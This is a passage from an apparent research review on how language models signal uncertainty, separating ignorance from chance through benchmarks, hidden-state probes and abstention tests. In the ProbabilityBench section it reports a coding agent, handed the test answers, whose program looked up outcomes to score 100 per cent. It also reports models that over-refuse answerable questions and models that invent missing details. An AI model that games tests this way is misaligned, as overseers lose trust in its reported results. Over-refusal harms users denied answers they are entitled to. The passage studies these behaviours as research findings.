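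Ambiguous questions make the uncertainty scores too low. The models usually picked one reading of the question and answered it consistently, so they appeared more certain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions. No model asked for clarification in more than 3.5 per cent of cases, and three of the five never did. The prompt may have contributed, since it called for a one-sentence reply and included the instruction to "provide only the answer".

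The effect of several right answers also depended on the model. With two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, some methods did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. These models may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it. With Llama 3.3 70B, every method's score fell by at least 0.39. With GPT-4.1, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.30, though GPT-4.1's figures rest on few errors, only 28 of them on the single-answer questions. The five methods that need only text also did worse on questions with several right answers when tested with the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

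By this measure, semantic entropy was still clearly better than random guessing. It scored much closer to guessing on MAQA*, which also penalizes a model for giving right answers in the wrong proportions. An overseer who only wants to catch errors can still get some use from it, but is likely to get many false alarms on questions with several right answers.

### Estimating the ambiguity separately

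A separate estimate of ambiguity might fix the scores if they fail because they don't measure how much of the uncertainty is harmless. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. A third program estimates how likely a question is to be ambiguous and weights the two predictions accordingly.

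One example is the question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number after which the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy put the probability of an error at 74 per cent because the model's answers varied. With an ambiguity estimate, this probability fell to almost zero, and the answer was acceptable.

With answers from Qwen3 14B, weighting by ambiguity raised the prediction-rejection ratio for semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the predictor already combined six uncertainty scores, the ratio rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

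Some of the improvement may have little to do with ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the score for iterative prompting rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with the estimated labels but stayed at 0.20 with the reference labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. It seems at least as likely that the ambiguity program picked up other signs of error, since the reference labels should otherwise have helped too. The reference labels for TriviaQA also came from a language model. The ambiguity estimates were only modestly accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

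Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue against measuring ambiguity by comparing a model's answers to clarified questions, as methods such as clarification ensembling do. They instead ask the model for clarifications, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. For example, the question "When did the series *The Office* end?" could refer to the British or the American version. If both are equally likely, the ambiguity is one bit, whether or not the model can give either date correctly.

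They prove that answers add nothing when each interpretation leads to one definite answer that no other interpretation shares. When those conditions fail, answers can mislead. A model that doesn't know when either series ended may guess the same year for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two paraphrases of the same question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't.

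In one experiment, the researchers kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, smaller models detected ambiguity less well, by up to 4.2 percentage points of AUROC, so the answer-based score partly reflected what the answering model knew.

Across three datasets, the method that leaves out answers detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method. The two approaches were about equal on AmbigQA. The biggest gain was on requests for database queries, where one meaning can be coded correctly in many ways. Leaving out the answers also reduced the number of output tokens per question on AmbigQA to 157, compared with 645 for clarification ensembling.

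An AUROC of 0.633 is still low for deciding when to ask a user what they meant. The method can also flag harmless ambiguity, as when two definitions of the tallest building in the world apply to the same building. It measures only ambiguity, so the coin question and the birth question both score zero because each has one interpretation. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that estimating ignorance still requires answers.

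### Exact odds from hidden details

Detecting ignorance is only half of the problem. When an outcome really is open, a model should also state the right odds, and real events make this hard to check. A company either defaults or doesn't, and neither result reveals whether 12 per cent was the right forecast. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this by simulating cases. A program draws all the details of a case, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome, and writes a memo that leaves some details out. Many different cases can produce the same memo, so the exact probability for a reader of the memo is

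p* = P(outcome and memo) / P(memo).

One set of memos describes papers submitted for peer review. Eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, earn points, with weights that depend on the type of paper. The program accepts a paper if its points plus a hidden random adjustment reach 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw. In one memo that shows all eight qualities, the points add up to 12.0. The adjustment is below zero 14 per cent of the time, and even the smallest such adjustment, −1, leads to rejection, so the probability of acceptance is exactly 86 per cent. If the memo left out the paper's novelty, which is low, a reader would have to allow for the possibility that it was higher, and the right probability would rise to about 93 per cent.

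A credit-risk memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow during a recession, but leaves out its cash reserves and when its debts fall due. The exact probability of default is 12.3 per cent. Most of this comes from the roughly 11 per cent chance that the company has both low reserves and large repayments due soon, a combination that leads to default in 97 per cent of cases.

The 12.3 per cent is chance only for someone who can see nothing but the memo. An overseer with access to the company's accounts could remove most of the uncertainty. The benchmark sets the boundary between ignorance and chance by fixing what the reader can see. This makes exact scoring possible but leaves out the overseer's decision whether to look further.

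### How close the models come

The models never see the rules. They receive example memos with their outcomes and have to estimate the probability for a new memo. Dai and colleagues score the estimate q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p* ‖ q) = p* ln(p* / q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*) / (1 − q))

This is the average extra logarithmic penalty for quoting q when the true probability is p*. For the paper with an 86 per cent chance of acceptance, the penalty is 0.16 nats for quoting 60 per cent and 0.86 nats for quoting 24 per cent. A nat is about 1.44 bits. Because the formula uses the exact probability, the score isn't affected by luck in the outcomes and doesn't include a penalty for the chance inherent in the case.

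The main comparison used 25 examples for each of 16 models. Eight were ordinary language models, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk and in a third set of memos, about whether an AI system had leaked a secret. Both cost much more to run than the decision models, and most of the best options at a given price were decision models. More expensive models didn't consistently give better probabilities.

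More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the divergence for a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, but for GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, it rose from 0.199 to 0.411. In credit risk, both models improved with examples.

The program accepts 24.1 per cent of all papers, so a forecaster who quotes 24.1 per cent for every paper is perfectly calibrated. But an editor couldn't use those forecasts to tell a paper with an 86 per cent chance from one that is almost certain to fail. The resulting KL divergence equals the mutual information between the memo and the outcome, which is everything the memo could have revealed about the outcome. It is about 0.36 nats for the peer-review memos in this comparison, calculated from the published entropies. Luna did better than this forecaster when given no examples and worse when given 50, though its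 results varied a lot between runs.

Knowing the true odds also helps expose cheating, because a perfect record over hundreds of partly random outcomes is suspicious. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers along with the training examples. One of its credit-risk programs looked up the outcomes and got 100 per cent of them right. Under the exact probabilities, the same decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1 per cent, below the 97.5 per cent achievable by the best possible reader of the memos.

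The benchmark also tests the method of Ahdritz and colleagues, which uses several outcomes per case to estimate how the true probabilities vary. With two outcomes per credit-risk case, the fitted distribution was close to that of the observed shares (an average distance of 0.017) but further from that of the true probabilities (0.144). Two tosses of a fair coin can only give a share of heads of 0, ½ or 1, so a set of identical coins appears to have different odds. An overseer who took these raw shares as the true probabilities would overestimate the model's ignorance. The gap narrows with more outcomes per case.

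### Stating 50 per cent and producing heads half the time

In ProbabilityBench, models state probabilities. In other tests, they act out a random process, and a model can be good at one task and bad at the other. GPT-4o described a fair coin correctly but returned heads in 85 per cent of the flips that Jang and colleagues requested. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes the same "knowing-doing gap" in models that understood a target distribution but failed to draw from it. The order of the options also changed the draws, which would not happen if the draws were fair. When the list was "up, down, left, right, fire", models tended to pick left and right, and a different order produced a different pattern.

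Nearly all the models tested by Zhao and colleagues failed when each draw was a separate request. When asked for a whole batch of draws, the median model passed on 7 per cent of the distributions. This small improvement may arise because a model writing a batch can use its earlier draws to balance the later ones, but balancing makes the draws depend on one another. The failures also appeared in practical tasks. The models didn't spread the correct answers evenly over the positions when writing multiple-choice questions, and they missed the requested mix of demographic groups when writing prompts for an image generator.

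Pass rates can make models look worse than they are, because a test with enough draws detects even tiny biases. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail a test of fairness after 40,000 flips. But GPT-4o's bias towards heads is large.

The right answer to a coin question also depends on its wording. *BayesBench* (2026) uses three versions of its prompt, which describe the coin as fair, describe its bias as unknown, or say nothing about it. As in the earlier comparison of coins, seeing one head should raise the forecast probability of heads on the next toss if the bias is unknown, but not if the coin is fair. The models answer A or B, and the researchers switch which letter stands for heads so that a habit of answering A doesn't look like a belief about the coin.

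This matters for any method that samples repeated answers. If an overseer asks GPT-4o to flip a coin many times, the entropy of its replies reflects how badly the model randomizes. If the overseer asks for the probability of heads instead, the model may reply "50 per cent" every time, which gives an entropy of zero. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and neither figure measures that. The model could also reply "50 per cent" every time to the birth question, so consistently stated odds don't distinguish ignorance from chance either.

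Biased draws are easier to fix than wrong odds. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) presents a version of rejection sampling meant to reduce the bias in models' coin flips. Rejection sampling discards some candidate draws so that the rest follow the intended distribution. Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications needing statistical guarantees should use external tools. The model can state the odds, and a random-number generator can make the draw.

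## Signs of ignorance in a model's internal activity

A model that answers 50 per cent to both the coin question and the birth question may still process the two questions differently. At every layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The output layer turns the final hidden state, h, into probabilities, and this step loses information. For example, doubling every number in h leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the network rescales h before using it. Liang and colleagues use such cases to prove that h can't be recovered from the probabilities, even though it determines them.

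A useful sign of ignorance in a model's hidden states would have to hold across questions on different topics. Two hidden states can differ just because one follows a question about a coin and reflects the word "coin".

### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for such signs with a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the numbers in h. Training it takes four steps:

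1. Run the model on many questions and record h at a fixed place, such as the middle layer at the last token of the question.
2. Label each question, for instance with 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that predict the labels best. The model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on new questions.

The probe's prediction is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

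For example, if h were just two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the weighted sum plus b would be 1 and the prediction would be 0.73.

Probes of this kind must be trained on examples that include wrong answers, and a model gives few of those if the only labelled questions are easy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a model to make it uncertain on easy questions, trains the probe on the altered model, and uses the probe on the original model with hard questions. The paper acknowledges that this creates a mismatch between training and use.

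If a probe does well on new questions, h contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information to produce its answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change h and see whether the answer changes.

The labels also limit what a probe can measure. If a model guesses on questions about both coins and births, a perfect probe for correctness will give 50 per cent for both, even if h differs clearly between them. To tell ignorance from chance, a probe must be trained on labels that distinguish the two.

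### Labels from a larger model

Such labels are hard to get for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probability of the next word. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, the 2024 paper with the example of Lake Vänern, Ahdritz and colleagues made the first direct attempt, using a larger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. When a small model is unsure of the next token, its uncertainty counts as ignorance if the larger model is almost certain, and as chance if the larger model is unsure too.

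The small model in the main experiment was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept only tokens for which this model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token as ignorance if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as chance if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a model's entropy is low throughout a passage it has memorized. The researchers also balanced the two labels after each preceding token, so that a probe couldn't score well just by learning, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

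They trained linear probes on these articles and tested them on other articles and on new kinds of text. The table gives the probes' AUROC for LLaMA and Pythia, a family of open models built for research.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
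| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

A threshold on LLaMA 7B's own entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia. The low score is partly by design, since all the tokens had similar entropy, but that similarity makes the test a good match for the problem of the coin and the birth dates. The probes also worked on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The results on code and parliamentary speeches suggest that the probes learned more than the habits of Wikipedia writers, but some of their success probably comes from simple cues in the wording. In Pythia 1.4B, even probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, could distinguish the labels.

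The high scores also depend on leaving out borderline cases. When the researchers included them and used a single cut-off of 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B with labels from the 65B model fell from 85 to about 75 per cent, and the probe did no better than guessing on cases close to the cut-off.

Ordinary text is harder still, because tokens that only the larger model is sure of are rare in it. On such text, a small neural network that estimated the larger model's entropy had a precision of 0.70 but a recall of only 0.14. An overseer could give some weight to the network's warnings, but the network would miss about six in seven of the tokens that only the larger model was sure of.

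### When the larger model is ignorant too

The weakest part of the method is its label for chance, which covers every token that the larger model is unsure of, including facts that neither model has learned. One test passage breaks off just after the first digit of what seems to be Anastas Ngjela's date of death. LLaMA 30B was unsure how the passage continued, so the method counted its uncertainty as chance, even though a date of death is something that someone could look up. The same rule would label the birth question as chance whenever the larger model didn't know the relevant dates.

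Many of the other tokens in this class involve several right answers rather than chance. One example is the word after "Sweden has beautiful".

The labels can also wrongly mark chance as ignorance. If the larger model has memorized a passage, it predicts with certainty words that could easily have been different, and the small model's reasonable uncertainty about them is labelled as ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues expect a bigger labelling model to have learned more facts but also to have memorized more text, so they don't predict whether it would make the task easier. In their experiments, labels from the 30B and 65B models gave similar results.

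The labels suit an overseer whose only option is to pass a question to the larger model, because they show when that model would be confident in its answer. They don't show whether a search or a library would help, and the larger model's confident answers may be wrong.

The researchers also tried to build a dataset with more reliable labels by turning facts from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts in both directions. For example, "Stockholm is located in" has one right answer, while "Sweden is home to" has many. The attempt failed because they couldn't make the prompts varied enough and the models often didn't respond as expected. Even a successful dataset would have tested questions with several right answers rather than chance.

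### Giving the model a hint

The same paper proposes a test that needs no labels and no training, though checking whether it works still requires the larger model. It is called the in-context learning test, after a language model's ability to pick up information from its prompt:

1. Give the model a prompt and record its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these tokens, build a new prompt that contains the original prompt, the token as a hint, a marker for the start of a new document, and then the original prompt again.
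3. Run the model on each new prompt and compute the entropy of its next prediction.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies. A low value suggests that the model copied a hint, which the test treats as a sign of ignorance.

This resembles pair prediction, but uses an existing model and its own guesses. We have a reason to expect ordinary training to produce the right behaviour. Two documents about the same lake will probably give the same location, so copying the location from one helps to predict the other. Copying an adjective helps much less.

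Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a network can learn to copy selectively. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of ones and zeros. The first digit of each question gave its type, the next digits identified the question, and the answer was a single digit. For one type, they drew each question's answer at random once and kept it. For the other, they drew a new answer each time the question appeared. Some training prompts already contained the target question with an answer, so the model could learn when copying helped.

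In the examples shown, the model first gave the two answers about equal probability for both types of question. After a hint, it gave the suggested answer a higher probability if the question had a fixed answer, even when the hint was wrong. If the answer was random, the hint did not change the probabilities. This is the ideal response to births and coins, but the first digit indicated the type of question.

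Real text has no such digit, and the results on it were much weaker. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. The test failed on Pythia, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, because the Pythia models copied the hint regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect they did this because of how Pythia's training data marked document boundaries. Removing the boundary marker from LLaMA's prompts lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

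With random tokens as hints, the AUROC was still 0.61, so the test seems to measure a general tendency to copy more than a response to a plausible answer. Anyone using the test on a new model would first have to check that the model doesn't copy every hint.

### Features for familiar names

The probes and the hints don't show which internal signals a model uses to decide whether to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the signals directly. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

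The signals were found with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, or feature, often responds to one recognizable thing. One feature responded to known names in all four categories, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

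The researchers then added these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it would normally decline to discuss, but on average reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

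These changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, so they don't show how much the features matter in normal use. The model also declined far less often when the researchers removed its ability to write in the unknown-name direction, which is better evidence. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

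In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. After the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess.

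This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active and held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked about a less famous researcher, without any intervention. The model seems to have treated recognizing the name as a sign that it could answer.

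This explanation is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

These features might separate the birth question from the coin question, because the first contains two obscure names and the second contains none. But they respond to names, and a familiar name can appear in either kind of question. Whether LeBron James will make his next free throw is a matter of chance, while a model asked for his great-grandmother's name probably doesn't know it. The known-name feature would respond to both questions. Neither group of researchers tested the features on chance events.

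### Probes that predict errors

Most other work on internal activity aims to predict wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model wrote anything. The feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed" in ordinary text. It also responds to "TBA", which can refer to something that nobody has decided yet, so the feature may not distinguish a missing fact from an open outcome.

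*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy. The method takes much less compute because it needs sampling only during training, and one version of the probe reads the hidden state before the answer begins. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would fail to separate ignorance from chance, and would miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

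Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use a method that needs no training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, and compute the probability of "yes" from its hidden states without generating a reply. The output layer can turn any hidden state into probabilities, so this gives a value for every layer and token. Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of these values, with the most weight near the last layer and the last token.

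Internal Confidence predicted whether Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, would answer trivia questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.647. The probability of "yes" at the last layer and token did just as well, at 0.649. Chen and colleagues say they mostly target ignorance, but they include only questions with definite answers, so the test can't show whether the score distinguishes ignorance from chance. It may not, because an honest model would also say that it can't accurately predict a coin toss.

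Liang and colleagues measured how much a model's hidden states help predict whether its answers are correct. They trained one classifier on features of 20 sampled answers, a second that added token probabilities, and a third that also added hidden states. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC for predicting correct answers rose from 0.871 to 0.884 and then to 0.908. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it rose from 0.922 to 0.929 and then to 0.965. The gains were small on average, but hidden states helped most with confident errors, which repeated sampling tends to miss. Liang and colleagues explicitly leave aside the distinction between ignorance and chance.

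### Wrong despite knowing the answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that language models can give a false answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. It also finds that existing techniques for reducing false answers do little against these errors.

*HACK* (2025) first checks that a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, to establish that the model knows the answer. The paper then tests whether a different prompt with the same meaning leads the model to a false answer.

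Even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would not flag these errors, because the model has the knowledge. An overseer who checks the answers against a reference book would still count them as ignorance. Rewording the question may expose them, since the model answers correctly with some wordings. But these studies classify only false answers, by how certain the model was and whether it had the knowledge, so they provide no test for chance.

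### Two scores along a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can track hidden states and probabilities along the way. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) computed separate scores for chance and ignorance at every token. They used two measures of chance, the entropy of the next token and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. Their ignorance score measures how much a token's probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They also computed all three scores for the final answer at each point in the reasoning.

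A simple classifier predicted whether the final answer would be right, using each score's average early, midway and late in the reasoning, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 on school mathematics problems and between 0.52 and 0.80 on logic puzzles. On the mathematics problems, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80 in the best case.

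When the answer was wrong, the chance scores were usually higher, but the ignorance score for the final answer was lower. The researchers suggest that a model that is reasoning wrongly takes poorly supported steps towards an answer that resembles its training data. The two kinds of score measure different things, but their names are misleading here because each problem has one right answer, so none of the uncertainty about that answer is due to chance. An overseer who took the names literally might leave wrong answers uncorrected.

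### Training a separate signal for chance

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also produces two scores, one for chance in the input and one for ignorance in the model, and it needs only one response. For the ignorance score, it mixes the hidden states of several late layers in random proportions, passes each mixture through the output layer, and uses the resulting predictions to estimate the uncertainty of each token. The paper proves that the estimate becomes more stable as the number of mixtures grows, but this doesn't show that the score measures ignorance.

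*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies models that first predict concepts people can understand and then use those concepts to reach a result. The ignorance score comes from disagreement within an ensemble, and a separate part of the model learns the chance score. The ignorance score was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the chance score was almost the same for both. This is closer to what an overseer needs than two scores that rise and fall together.

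The chance score tracked disagreement between human labellers only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. To get a similar signal in a chatbot, developers would probably have to collect several people's independent answers to the same questions, which pair prediction also requires.

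## Tests of whether models say they do not know

Few overseers can read a model's hidden states, but all of them can see whether it writes "I don't know". That reply is useful only if the model declines when it should, declines only when it should, and gives the right reason. A model that declined every question would meet the first condition but be useless. If a model declined the right questions but always gave unclear wording as the reason, an overseer would keep asking users to clarify questions that a dictionary could answer.

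Researchers usually score a model's refusals by recall, the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. Few tests grade the model's reason for declining.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, an early test with 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and 2,337 answerable ones from standard question collections. GPT-4 got an F1 of 75 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, compared with 85 per cent for two human volunteers. Declining every question in the full set would give an F1 of 47 per cent.

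In SelfAware, declining an answerable question always counts as a mistake, on the assumption that models have learned the answers from Wikipedia. GPT-4 got only 43 per cent of the answerable questions right, so an honest "I don't know" would often have lowered its score.

### Six reasons to decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. It groups the datasets by the reason for declining to answer. The last column of the table applies the earlier definition of ignorance, which depends on what an overseer could do.

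| Reason to decline | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved problem or a future event | Often nothing yet |
| False premise | How fast leopards with wings fly | Correcting the premise |
| Stale | A current-affairs question whose answer changed after training | A search |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted choice | No fact would settle it |
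| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details | The missing details |
| Underspecified intent | A question that depends on an unnamed country | Asking the user |

The birth question from earlier sections would count as answerable in this benchmark, because the dates are on record. The closest match to the coin question is a question about a future event, which is in the same category as unsolved problems. Models also get no extra credit for giving the right reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable.

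A reply counts as an abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, expresses real uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out a fault in the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judges the replies, and it matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. Its prompt includes the correct label for the question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relied on this label, it would score models too highly.

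Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. Precision was generally high, so the models' main error was answering when they should have abstained.

Adding a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, that described when to decline raised recall without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes how models reason about uncertainty, but the gain suggests that the models could already recognize some of the faulty questions they had been answering.

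### What reasoning training does

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made s1.1 more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, the models often made one up.

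As the reasoning limit for s1.1 rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model's accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its recall on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Another experiment suggests that the training reward is a cause. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, released a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories during the first two stages, which used example replies and then preferences between pairs of replies. It got worse after the third, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check.

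The reasoning text often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say so. An overseer who read the reasoning would get more warnings but also more false alarms, since precision fell when the judge considered the reasoning.

Later results show that the effect isn't universal. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that ordinary chat models were better at abstaining, but the difference came from four of the six pairs of models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which uses 6,069 robot tasks, higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models abstain less. However, in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly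 more with reasoning than without, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. Many of AbstentionBench's questions are faulty, and a model trained only on solvable problems has had little practice at noticing faults. Fan and colleagues asked about obscure or invented things, such as little-known artworks and nonexistent research papers. With such questions, a model has to notice that it can't recall something, and thinking for longer could help.

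Fan and colleagues' models also declined to answer more often about invented artworks or papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave traces in the training data, so guesses about them are sometimes correct. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers, when it recognized his name but lacked the answer. Tests that use invented names may therefore overstate how well models recognize their ignorance about real but obscure people, such as those in the birth question.

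### Declining too often

Two models can answer correctly equally often but differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the subject in 38.8 per cent of cases. Llama was wrong in 30 per cent and declined to answer in the remaining 31 per cent, while Gemma was wrong in 59 per cent and hardly ever declined.

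On the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which the paper describes as excessive. But a high refusal rate is a fault only if the model could have answered correctly. Checking this would require making each model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right.

*PhantomBench* (2026) checks for excessive caution by asking about real concepts as well as invented ones. Models that declined to answer more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their apparent skill was general caution. Six models gave false answers more often when asked what an invented concept meant (33 per cent of the time) than when asked whether it existed (16 per cent). A user who doesn't suspect that a concept is invented will probably ask what it means.

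### Asking for the reason

Ability to give the right reason is the subject of UA-Bench, which Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. It has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. A model reasons step by step and then has to end with one of three outputs:

- **An answer**, if it is very confident that the question has a single correct answer and that it has found it.
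- **"Data uncertain"**, if the question is so ambiguous or incomplete that even perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't settle it.
- **"Model uncertain"**, if the question has a single correct answer that the model can't confidently produce without tools.

An overseer should ask the user for details when the label is "data uncertain" and use a search engine or calculator when it is "model uncertain".

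The dataset specifies which questions are faulty, but whether a question should get the "model uncertain" label depends on the model being tested. The label is correct for any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly. The same mathematics problem can therefore call for an answer from one model and an admission of its limits from another.

Ren and colleagues compute an F1 score for each label, adjusted so that the number of faulty questions and the number of failures carry equal weight. Let m be the share of its own failures that a model labels "model uncertain", and let g be the share of faulty questions to which it gives the same label. The score for recognizing its own limits then simplifies to

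F1 = 2m / (1 + m + g).

The score for faulty questions is calculated the same way, with the two categories swapped. A model that labelled everything "model uncertain" would score 66.7 per cent for recognising its own limits and zero for recognising faulty questions. A model that never answered and picked between the two labels at random would score 50 per cent on both.

The table shows six of the 18 models, with all figures in per cent. Knowledge tasks test facts and reasoning tasks test mathematics.

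| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Faulty questions (F1) | Own limits (F1) | Reasoning: accuracy | Faulty questions (F1) | Own limits (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
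| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on knowledge tasks, but it scored only 29.0 on its own limits, compared with 72.0 on faulty questions. Since each question gets only one output, the scores imply that it cited its own limits in 17 to 24 per cent of its failures. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or labelled the question faulty. Its two scores average 50.5, about the same as choosing labels at random.

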